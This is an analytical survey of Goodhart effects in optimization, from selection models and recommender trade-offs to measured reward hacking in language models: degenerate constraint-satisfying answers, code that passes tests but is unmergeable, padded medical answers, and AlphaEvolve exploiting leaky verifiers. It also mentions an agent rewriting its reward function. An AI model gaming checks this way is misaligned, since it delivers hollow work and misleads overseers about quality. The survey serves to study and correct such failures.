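With a noisy score, the team should still choose the candidate with the highest $U$, because its expected $V$ is also the highest. Halving the score gives an unbiased estimate of its $V$. The team can also reduce the noise by averaging four independent timings of each procedure, which raises the correlation with true speed from 0.71 to 0.89 and the winner's expected advantage among 1,000 candidates from 2.29 to 2.90. If the team mainly wants to know how good its winner is, it can use one timing to choose and another to estimate, as machine-learning researchers do when they set aside test data.

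Most of this does not help when the measure omits something. Choosing the highest $X$ is still sensible if nothing else is known, but a second exact measurement of $X$ only repeats the first, and the forecast needs no correction if $Y$ is independent of $X$. Information about $Y$ does help, even if it is poor. Suppose each candidate comes with a reading of $Y$ whose variance is half signal and half noise. Adding half of that reading to $X$ raises the winner's expected $V$ from 3.24 to 3.97, which recovers more than half of what selecting on $X$ alone misses.

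Sometimes the omitted part of an objective is hard to put into a formula. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2007) surveyed the pay of managers at American car dealerships and received 326 responses. Many dealerships paid a second or third bonus based on a different measure, apparently to rebalance the incentives that the main bonus created. None put customer satisfaction into a bonus formula. Those that wanted to reward it used discretionary bonuses, which depend on a supervisor's judgement.

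Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about how it will be paid. In the model in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), the principal commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each of which favours a different task. A risk-averse agent then balances its effort across the two tasks as a form of insurance. An optimizer that maximizes its average score would instead respond to the average of the two formulas, so the principal might as well use that average openly. In either case, both tasks must already be measurable.

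### Whether the loss is gaming

One could reasonably object that none of this belongs under Goodhart's law. Goodhart's own version concerns a regularity that collapses under pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Nothing collapses in the models above. The clock was imperfect before the search and is no worse afterwards, and an extra unit of $X$ is worth as much at the top of the range as in the middle. If the regressional effect means only that people can't perfectly optimize what they can't perfectly measure, the category is too broad to be informative. One could drop the category, or apply the law only to losses beyond those the original imperfection implied.

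One argument for the category is that the size of the loss may surprise people. Among the top 1% of candidates by proxy, the correlation between proxy and goal falls from 0.71 to about 0.30, in both the noisy case and the omission case. It falls because these candidates hardly differ on the proxy, so nearly all the remaining variation in $V$ comes from elsewhere. A designer who looked only at these candidates might wrongly conclude that the measure had broken. The objection seems right about the mechanism, even if the warning is useful.

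Economists' distinction between distortion and manipulation makes the word "gaming" even harder to justify here. Gibbs and colleagues consider the two "different ideas", though they note that people often call both gaming. Distortion comes from badly balanced weights in the original scheme. Manipulation comes later, when an employee uses private knowledge to raise the measure without raising the firm's value. Selecting on an exact $X$ involves no manipulation, since every unit of $X$ is something the designers want.

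Ederer and colleagues use "gaming" more broadly, for any exploitation of an incentive scheme that serves the agent and harms the designer's objectives. They include diverting effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. That could cover some omissions, but not the independent case, in which the winner's $Y$ is average, no effort has been diverted from it, and $V$ has gone up. A regressional loss like this harms the designers only by comparison with the best candidate in the batch, which they could not have identified with their measure. If that counted as harm, any choice made on incomplete information, even by coin toss, would be gaming.

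## When more optimization makes things worse: the extremal effect

In the selection models above, a longer search never turned a useful proxy into a harmful one. It can do so if the relationship between proxy and goal changes at high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *extremal* effect. Selection pushes the proxy far outside the range in which people observed the relationship, and it may not hold there.

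### A correlation that runs out of room

Garrabrant illustrated the effect with a proxy $U$ and a goal $V$ that are jointly normal and positively correlated. He then removed every point outside a large circle, to represent a limit on what is possible. Let $U$ and $V$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.71 as before, and let the circle have radius 5, so that $U^2+V^2<25$.

In a small search, the circle hardly matters. The winner among 1,000 candidates has a $U$ of about 3.2 and a $V$ of about 2.3. But the circle limits $V$ to 4 when $U$ is 3, to 3 when $U$ is 4, and to just under 1 when $U$ is 4.9. Beyond a $U$ of about 4.1, the highest possible $V$ is lower than the correlation would predict. A long enough search ends near $U=5$ and $V=0$.

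So few points lie near that edge that they barely affect the overall correlation, and a designer who checked a thousand ordinary candidates would see nothing wrong. Random sampling would need tens of billions of candidates to find one with a $U$ of 4.9. An optimizer that improves its candidates step by step could find one much sooner.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways the effect arises. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds everywhere, but people have approximated it with a formula that is accurate only near the values they have seen, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In *regime change*, the relationship itself changes at extreme values. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is accurate near the ground fails higher up. Garrabrant's circle works like a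 regime change, because past a certain point the limit on what is possible matters more than the correlation.

### Attributes that compete for a resource

When $U$ omits part of what we value, a high $U$ still has value of its own, unlike in Garrabrant's example. More optimization therefore makes things worse only if it destroys more value in the unmeasured part than it adds in the measured part. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when this happens.

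In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, and the designers' utility $V(s)$ rises with each of them. The proxy $U$ includes only $J<L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states are possible. $C$ rises with every attribute, so once $C(s)=0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value, $b_i$. The optimizer moves through possible states until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest possible value. This is the only assumption about how the optimizer works.

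Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can total at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, whereas community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

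Suppose the system's four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the optimizer raises the first two equally while taking equally from the other two. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. The example needs this floor because the squares would rise again below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
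| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Every score in the proxy column is accurate, so even a perfect checker would change none of them. The designers also wanted revenue and good engagement for their own sake, so the error is an omission from the objective. Running the optimizer still leaves them worse off than not running it.

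Utility turns down because each further gain in revenue takes away more diversity. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. At 5, 5, 5, 5 the loss equals the gain, and when revenue reaches 7, the loss is seven times the gain. Utility falls fastest at the very end. When the proxy is at 14, 99% of its maximum, utility is back at its starting value of 16. It then falls by 1.86 points as the proxy gains its last 0.14.

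Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 explains why diversity and well-being end at zero. For any continuous proxy that rises with each of its $J<L$ attributes, if the optimizer's path $s^{(t)}$ settles at a state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k=b_k \quad\text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise a mentioned one. So the optimization can settle only where every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and point out that the final state may not even be suboptimal.

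An optimizer can drive an unmeasured attribute to its minimum without lowering utility. Suppose $a$ is measured, $c$ is unmeasured, utility equals $a+c$, and $a+c$ can be at most 8. Starting from $a=1$ and $c=7$, the optimizer ends at $a=8$ and $c=0$. The unmeasured attribute has fallen to its minimum, as the theorem requires, but utility is still 8 because each unit of $c$ was traded for one unit of $a$.

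With a fixed rate of exchange, optimizing the proxy can even lead to the best possible state. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a case in which $x+y$ is at most 5, utility is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. If neither $x$ nor $y$ can be negative, maximizing $y$ gives a utility of 10, the highest available. Using $x$ as the proxy instead would give 5, the lowest utility possible when the whole resource is used. In such cases, whether the proxy helps is settled from the start, as it was by the sign of $1+w\rho$ in the selection model. Utility rises and then falls only if the rate changes along the way.

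### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimizing a partial measure can do unlimited harm. Call optimization *v-costly* if fully optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to $v$ or lower. The set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ V(s)\ge v\}$$

is compact for every $v$ if and only if the following holds for every $v$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy with $J<L$ attributes, and every attribute $k$ that the proxy leaves out: there is some level $B$ such that optimization is v-costly whenever $b_k<B$.

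*Compact* here means closed and bounded, so changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $v$. The one-for-one trade fails this condition because the definition of the set does not include the floors, so $a$ can rise and $c$ can fall forever while their sum stays at 8.

Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with a utility of at least $v$, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimizer can lower $k$ a little and raise a measured attribute, provided the floor under $k$ leaves room. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least $v$, so its utility must be below $v$. The same is true of the states the optimizer reaches afterwards.

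Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to recognize. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

$$\frac{\partial V/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of the resource spent on it. Given some further technical assumptions, the set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero. This happens when people value each extra unit less, or when each extra unit uses more of the resource. In the recommender example, sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.07 as revenue goes from 1 to 7. In the one-for-one trade it is always 1.

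One of Neth's two objections to treating compactness as the explanation of why proxies fail is that the theorem requires a sufficiently low floor, and actual floors may be higher. Suppose that $2^x+2^y$ is at most 20, neither attribute can go below zero, utility is $x+y$ and the proxy is $x$. Optimizing the proxy leads to about $x=4.25$ and $y=0$. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point was $(3,3)$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it was $(2,2)$. Compactness holds in both cases, but only the first is a loss.

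The other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If $v$ is below that limit, every possible state is good enough, so the set of good-enough states is unbounded. Neth's example replaces $x+y$ with $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which ranks all states in the same order. The optimizer makes the same choice and the designers end up with the same disappointing state, but compactness now fails.

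Both objections seem right. They narrow what Theorem 2 establishes but do not affect the arithmetic of the recommender. Compactness is a condition for losses that could grow without limit if the floors were low enough, and ordinary losses can occur without it. Neth adds that convergence results of this kind concern the long run and do not show how soon the damage comes.

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy would not eliminate the risk. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They consider states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, and prove that if any of these states is bad for people, some proxy of this kind will lead to it. In their example, a system running a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer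 satisfaction, but it may still spend its whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible.

This result shows that such proxies exist, as Cross and colleagues stress, but it doesn't give the probability of ending up with one. The size of the error matters too. If the recommender's proxy included all four attributes but gave revenue and engagement twice the weight of the others, optimization would end at a utility of 18.97, close to the best possible 20. With ten times the weight, it would end at 15.48, again below the starting value.

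### Effort drawn away from unmeasured tasks

Economists had described the same kind of competition in the workplace, where tasks compete for an employee's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills to teach the basic skills on the test. Since basic skills are worth having and a test can measure them accurately, the opponents were worried about what the test left out.

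Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to questions on a statewide test. Here the checker was fooled, because a perfect test of the students' skills would have given lower scores. The same bonus can encourage both kinds of failure, and better test security would prevent only the cheating.

Their model shows how much the bonus should shrink. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. Let $C_{12}$ be the rate at which effort on one raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ the rate at which effort on higher-order thinking raises its own further cost. Suppose that tests measure basic skills perfectly and cannot measure higher-order thinking at all. If the best arrangement has the teacher doing some of both, the best bonus rate for basic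 skills is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

If the tasks do not interfere, $C_{12}$ is zero and the bonus should equal $B_1$, the full value of the work. If $B_1=B_2$ and $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, the bonus should be half as large, and if $C_{12}=C_{22}$, there should be no bonus. If teaching one kind of skill makes it easier to teach the other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger than $B_1$. These results hold even if the test scores are a perfect measure, so the case for a weaker incentive does not depend on doubts about them.

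In their more extreme example, a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. If time spent on punctuality is interchangeable with time spent on care, even a small bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put no effort into care. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

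The fixed wage works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. A search program has no such default, and without a score it can only choose at random. Their suggestion to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another might carry over better, but it would not help the recommender, because a single ranking determines both revenue and diversity.

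### Krakovna and Kumar's mapping

Krakovna and Kumar added the model and implementation levels to DeepMind's scheme in 2019. They also matched the gaps between levels with types of Goodhart effect.

| Gap between levels | Problem | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and model | Choosing a formalism that is practical but can still express what the designers want | Regressional |
| Model and design | Specification gaming | Extremal, through regime change |
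| Model and design | Side effects | Extremal, through model insufficiency |
| Design and implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation and revealed | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None |

The *causal* effect occurs when an agent intervenes on a measure, or on something that influences it, in a way that bypasses the goal. In Krakovna and Kumar's example, a program is supposed to deliver diamonds in a simulated world. If the program alters the reward function to reward rocks, its reward increases without any increase in the number of diamonds.

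One way to distinguish specification gaming from side effects is by how the designers' preferred outcome scores on the proxy. In specification gaming, that outcome scores higher than any similar outcome, but a very different one scores higher still. A boat that follows the racetrack may score better than one that strays slightly, but worse than one that circles in the lagoon. In side effects, the preferred outcome gets the highest possible score, but so do many others, because the proxy ignores some of the differences between them. A robot rewarded only for moving a box gets the same reward whether or not it breaks a vase.

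Krakovna and Kumar were unsure about the boundary between regressional and extremal effects, because a badly chosen formalism could depart systematically from the designers' wishes and so produce extremal effects as well. The matrix search somewhat supports this doubt, since a procedure's coefficients leave out the time a chip spends moving data. If the procedures with the fewest multiplications also tended to move the most data, the gap between ideal and model would matter most at the best scores. Krakovna and Kumar also thought the *adversarial* effect, in which another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends, could occur at almost any level.

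The recommender fits neither description of an extremal effect. Its proxy is flat with respect to diversity and well-being, as in a side effect, but the designers' favourite outcome (5, 5, 5, 5) scores only 10 on the proxy, so it does not tie with the maximum of 14.14. It also does not beat the outcomes close to it, as it would in specification gaming, because giving up some diversity for a little more revenue always raises the score.

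Flatness alone makes an optimizer indifferent, as it is between Strassen's and Winograd's methods, while competition for a resource pushes it in one direction. The vase example can fit either case. If the reward covers only delivering the box, going around the vase scores the same as going through it, but if the reward also favours speed and the vase is on the quickest route, the optimizer scores higher by breaking it. Leaving something out of the objective can therefore produce either a harmless tie or steady pressure against it, and the designers' objective can look much the same in both cases.

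### Remedies and their limits

One group of remedies has the system optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists these under limiting capabilities. The simplest is to stop early, which in the recommender example means stopping when the proxy reaches 10. But the designers can't identify that point from the proxy alone, because the score rises steadily before and after it. They also need some information about the attributes they left out.

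Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, without further assumptions, the only safe choice is not to start optimizing. An optimizer could give up an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue and still raise the proxy. They therefore assume an *efficient* optimizer, which reduces the attributes the proxy leaves out only as much as it must to increase the ones it includes.

Optimizing some proxies does harm from the beginning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. One proxy rewards poor outputs that are rare at first. As optimization gets stronger, true reward rises to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398, so stopping early would help. The other proxy most overrates an output that is already common, and true reward declines from the start.

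*Quantilization*, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues suggest as an alternative to maximizing, selects an action at random from the top fraction $q$. In Garrabrant's example, a random pick from the top 1% has an average $U$ of about 2.7 and an average $V$ of about 1.9, however long the search goes on. It stays well away from the edge of the circle, but its average $V$ is lower than the 2.3 that the winner among 1,000 candidates achieves. With $q$ at 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under a purely random choice. This keeps very rare disasters unlikely, but offers little protection if the harmful action is already common, as in the second faulty proxy example.

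Impact measures are meant to protect whatever the objective leaves out. In the ideal version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the optimizer must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. With a suitably chosen proxy, any gain in the score is then an equal gain in utility. In the recommender example, however, holding diversity and well-being at 7 each uses 98 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement at 1 each are already the best use of the remaining 2, so the optimizer can't raise the score. Under this constraint, improvement is possible only if the starting point leaves resources unused or balances the measured attributes poorly.

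Their other proposal is to update the objective as the work proceeds. At each step, the designers build a proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. If the optimizer is efficient and the world stays close to where the step began, a higher proxy score then guarantees higher utility. In the recommender example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement and stop at 5, 5, 5, 5, where all four sensitivities are equal.

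Combining updates with frozen attributes gives a stronger guarantee. If each proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes while the others stay fixed, the process converges to the best possible state under the model's assumptions. The recommender reaches that state in two steps. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and utility to 18, and trading engagement against well-being then brings utility to 20.

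These guarantees hold only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and leaves them free to change its objective. The designers also have to know how the sensitivities compare at each step. For the recommender, they would have to track community well-being, which they left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

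## Measured cases in language models: constraints met and tests passed

The recommender is an invented example. Training a language model against a programmed check can provide real measurements of the same problem if someone also measures what the check leaves out.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses IFBench, a benchmark from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). Each IFBench prompt contains a request and a constraint on the form of the answer, such as a rule that it must include exactly five numbers. A program checks whether the response meets the constraint, but not whether it answers the request. To measure answer quality, Yoon and colleagues had three other language models rate each response from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings.

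DeepSeek V4 Pro explained one topic well without constraints, scoring 9.33 for quality. With the five-number rule added, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which met the rule but scored 2.00. Every leading model in the comparison answered well without constraints and worse with them, and quality fell most in the models that met the most constraints.

### What training on the check did

Yoon and colleagues tested the effect of training by rewarding small models only for meeting constraints. The five settings were Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints, and the reward was the share of constraints that the response met. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, and answer quality fell from 4.51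 to 2.96.

Part of that loss could come from obeying the constraints, since some of them make a good answer harder to write. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. In one example, a user asks what a piece of Python code does and says that no word may appear more than five times. The original model complied with a short explanation that scored 7. The trained model answered with the single word "config", which also complied but scored 1.

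Yoon and colleagues call this reward hacking. As with the leap-year program, whether the checker scored the response wrongly depends on what counts as the stated objective. The prompt asks for an explanation, so a perfect checker of the whole prompt would reject "config". If the stated objective is the constraint alone, the score is correct and the case is substitution, because nobody wants a lack of repetition without an explanation. Pyatkin and colleagues limited their constraints to ones a program can check, and they acknowledge that these may sometimes seem unnatural or contrived, which makes it even less likely that anyone wants them for their own sake.

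By contrast, a thin but correct explanation in the required form gives the user both things the prompt asked for and lacks only depth, which the prompt did not mention. This is omission on either reading. The average loss of 1.55 points covers both thin and useless responses and does not show how much comes from each.

The quality scores also have weaknesses. For the training results, a single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually gave the ratings, and no human checked them. Its instructions listed depth and creativity among the criteria, so a constraint that forces a short answer could lower the rating even if the answer is as good as the constraint allows. Other evidence supports the scores, though. The average response from the smallest model without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens (words or parts of words) to 152. On three other benchmarks, which also cover content and usefulness, the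 trained models beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

The constraint scores are also less exact than they look, because Yoon and colleagues use IFBench's "loose" accuracy. In IFEval, an older benchmark of the same kind, a loose check also passes a response that would comply if its first line, last line or formatting marks were removed. A response can therefore pass while breaking the constraint as written. Loose scoring can't explain the fall in quality, which the judge rated separately, and DeepSeek's response does contain five numbers.

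### The term the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing from the reward. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x).$$

The last term is the same for every response, so the most probable response to the full prompt is the one that maximizes the sum of the first two terms on the right.

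The first term measures whether the response meets the constraint, and the programmed check is used as a proxy for it. The second measures how likely the response would be as a reply to the request alone. With a perfect check, the first term is zero for every response that complies and minus infinity for every other. The ranking of compliant responses should therefore depend on the second term, but the reward omits it, so "config" and a full explanation receive the same reward.

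An obvious repair is to reward likelihood too. Yoon and colleagues used the original model to compute $\ell$, the average log-probability per token of each response given the request alone. They then added a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ for responses that met at least one constraint. Likelihood rose, but quality fell further than under the check alone, and responses became long and repetitive. Only 17.7% of their two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

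One reason is that the bonus uses an average, while the second term in the formula sums over all tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model adds 400 repetitive tokens that average −0.1. The sum falls from −150 to −190, so the longer response is less probable, but the average rises from −1.5 to −0.38. Another problem is that a likely response isn't necessarily a good one.

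Their solution, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within limits. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The likelihoods of these answers, both scored as replies to the request alone, set the lower and upper limits respectively. A new response whose likelihood falls between them earns its usual reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint. Below the lower limit it earns only the usual reward, and above the upper limit it earns nothing. The bonus is small, but training compares several responses to the same prompt, so the bonus can rank one response above another that meets the same constraints.

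Removing either limit brought back one of the earlier failures, as these results for the smallest model without reasoning show.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint check alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
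| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

CALIF averaged 34.64 for constraint satisfaction and 4.59 for quality across all five settings. It kept about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction without the loss of quality. The first 7.66 points of that gain therefore did not require a loss of quality, though the remaining points may require one.

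The method relies on the original model already answering requests well, because that model's answers set the limits. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the likelihood bonus with one based on a larger language model's quality ratings, Tülu 3 scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 under CALIF, but met fewer constraints.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

Software tests are a clearer case of omission, because working code has some value even if it is badly written. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code).

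In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human authors' tests in 38% of runs. METR researchers reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other faults such as wordy or fragile code, and one did not work correctly.

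The incorrect one passed because the tests were too weak. The other three did what the tests were meant to establish but lacked other things the projects required. One task was to write a function that cuts text into pieces without splitting an emoji made up of several characters. The agent's function behaved just like the human author's, but it repeated the work of an existing function, and the submission lacked proper tests and documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

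On average, they estimated that repairing the four submissions that had passed would take 26 minutes, while the original tasks took people 1.3 hours. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that the agent had already done most of the work, so the failures were omissions rather than substitutions. The formatting problems are a partial exception. The agent was instructed to run the projects' formatting checks, so at least some of those faults violated a written instruction that the tests did not cover.

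In a second, larger study, METR (2026) asked four project maintainers to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and did not know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

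That gap combines several kinds of rejection, so it is not a measure of omission. Maintainers could reject a change for failing to fix the issue, for breaking other code or for poor code quality. If the issue remained unfixed, the tests had wrongly counted it as fixed. Poor quality in a working change is a case of omission. A change that fixes the issue but breaks something else is like the robot that delivers the box and knocks over the vase. The technology news site The Decoder reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more changes that passed the tests but failed to fix the problem than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

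Strict reviewers do not account for the whole gap. Even when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were about half their test scores. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and clearer instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

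Neither study trained a model on these tests, so neither shows how optimizing for them would affect documentation or style. In the 2025 study, faults in documentation and style were about as common in the 11 runs that failed the tests as in the four that passed. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it fits the independent case of the regressional effect, in which choosing code that passes its tests would leave its documentation no better or worse than average.

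### Optimizing harder

Yoon and colleagues varied the strength of optimization by changing the coefficient on the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. A smaller coefficient lets training change the model more. For the smallest model without reasoning, a coefficient of 0.05 raised constraint satisfaction by only 0.78 points and left quality at 3.98. With a coefficient of 0.001, constraint satisfaction rose by 19.22 points and quality fell to 2.16.

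This loss looks more like the competition in the recommender example. It does not fit the independent case, in which the omitted quality would have stayed near 3.98. Responses shortened most under constraints on word choice, where constraint satisfaction also rose most and quality fell most. A short response has fewer chances to break a rule about words, so cutting content is an easy way to comply.

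It is harder to say whether the effect is extremal, which would require the relationship between compliance and value to change as optimization continues. The results could also come from a constant trade-off between quality and compliance. Between the two settings, quality fell by about 0.1 points for each extra point of compliance. At the same rate, the first 0.78 points of compliance would have lowered quality by less than 0.1 points, which is easy to miss. Finding a point where total value starts to fall would also require deciding how much compliance is worth relative to quality.

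Arunkumar and colleagues avoided the need for a judge by training models on a task where a program can compute both the rewarded and omitted parts of the objective. In the experiment on access-control decisions, one run rewarded only *recall* ($R$), the share of a minimal explanation's features that the model names. This left out *precision* ($P$), the share of the named features that are relevant. The full faithfulness score combines the two as $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. Because the recall score is accurate, any loss from ignoring precision is due to the omission rather than to measurement error.

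Suppose a decision has one minimal explanation with three features. Naming two of them gives a recall of 2/3, a precision of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.80. Adding the third raises recall and $F_1$ to 1. If the model instead names eight features to be sure of including all three, recall is 1, but precision is 3/8 and $F_1$ falls to 0.55. Recall is a good guide while the model is missing relevant features, but a model that is unsure which features matter can also raise recall by naming too many. An extremal effect requires this kind of change in the relationship between a measure and its goal.

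The measured effect was smaller. By the end of training, recall-based reward reached 0.974, the average number of named features rose from 6.1 to 7.4, and $F_1$ fell from 0.731 to 0.692. If the two $F_1$ estimates are independent, that drop is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance. Two runs trained on the full score reached an average of 0.871. The evidence that rewarding recall alone missed a possible improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made explanations worse than before. In a second implementation, the run rewarded for recall again ended below one trained on the full score, this time by 0.122 (standard error 0.026). All models in these experiments had at most about 4 billion parameters.

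Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report larger losses in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but their check is less reliable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, and a second language model scored each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Criteria for including facts, disclaimers or stylistic features made up 90.2% of the weight, while only 8.6% was for avoiding errors and other unwanted content.

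Three other language models then compared answers from before and after training. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
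| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness is valuable in a medical answer, so much of this loss seems to come from what the rubric left out. The rubric gave errors a little weight, so it also resembles the proxies of Cross and colleagues, which include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which left more room for padding and mistakes.

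The check was not exact, however. All three judges rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, depending on the point in training, so false credit probably explains some of the result. The judges' instructions also affected the overall ratings, because they required a long answer with several errors to be rated below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it decides in advance how to weigh completeness against correctness.

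Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. During training, the model's score on those criteria rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while the overall rating the judges gave without using the criteria fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

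## Exactly checked results in mathematics and algorithm search

Nobody can rescore a medical answer perfectly, so it is hard to say how much of the loss in the rubric experiment came from false credit. Mathematics often allows a perfect check, so it is easier to see what can still disappoint people when the score is accurate.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, and a scoring program, usually supplied by the user, runs each new version and gives it a numerical score. In the standard setup, each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution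 in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve made small improvements on 23 of the 67 problems.

### Impossible scores

Some of these problems ask for a function with a property that must hold at infinitely many points, but a program can test only finitely many. For example, the polynomial $(x-0.3)(x-0.4)$ is never negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.35. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search exploited "leaky" verifiers of this kind, and they call this a "cheating phenomenon".

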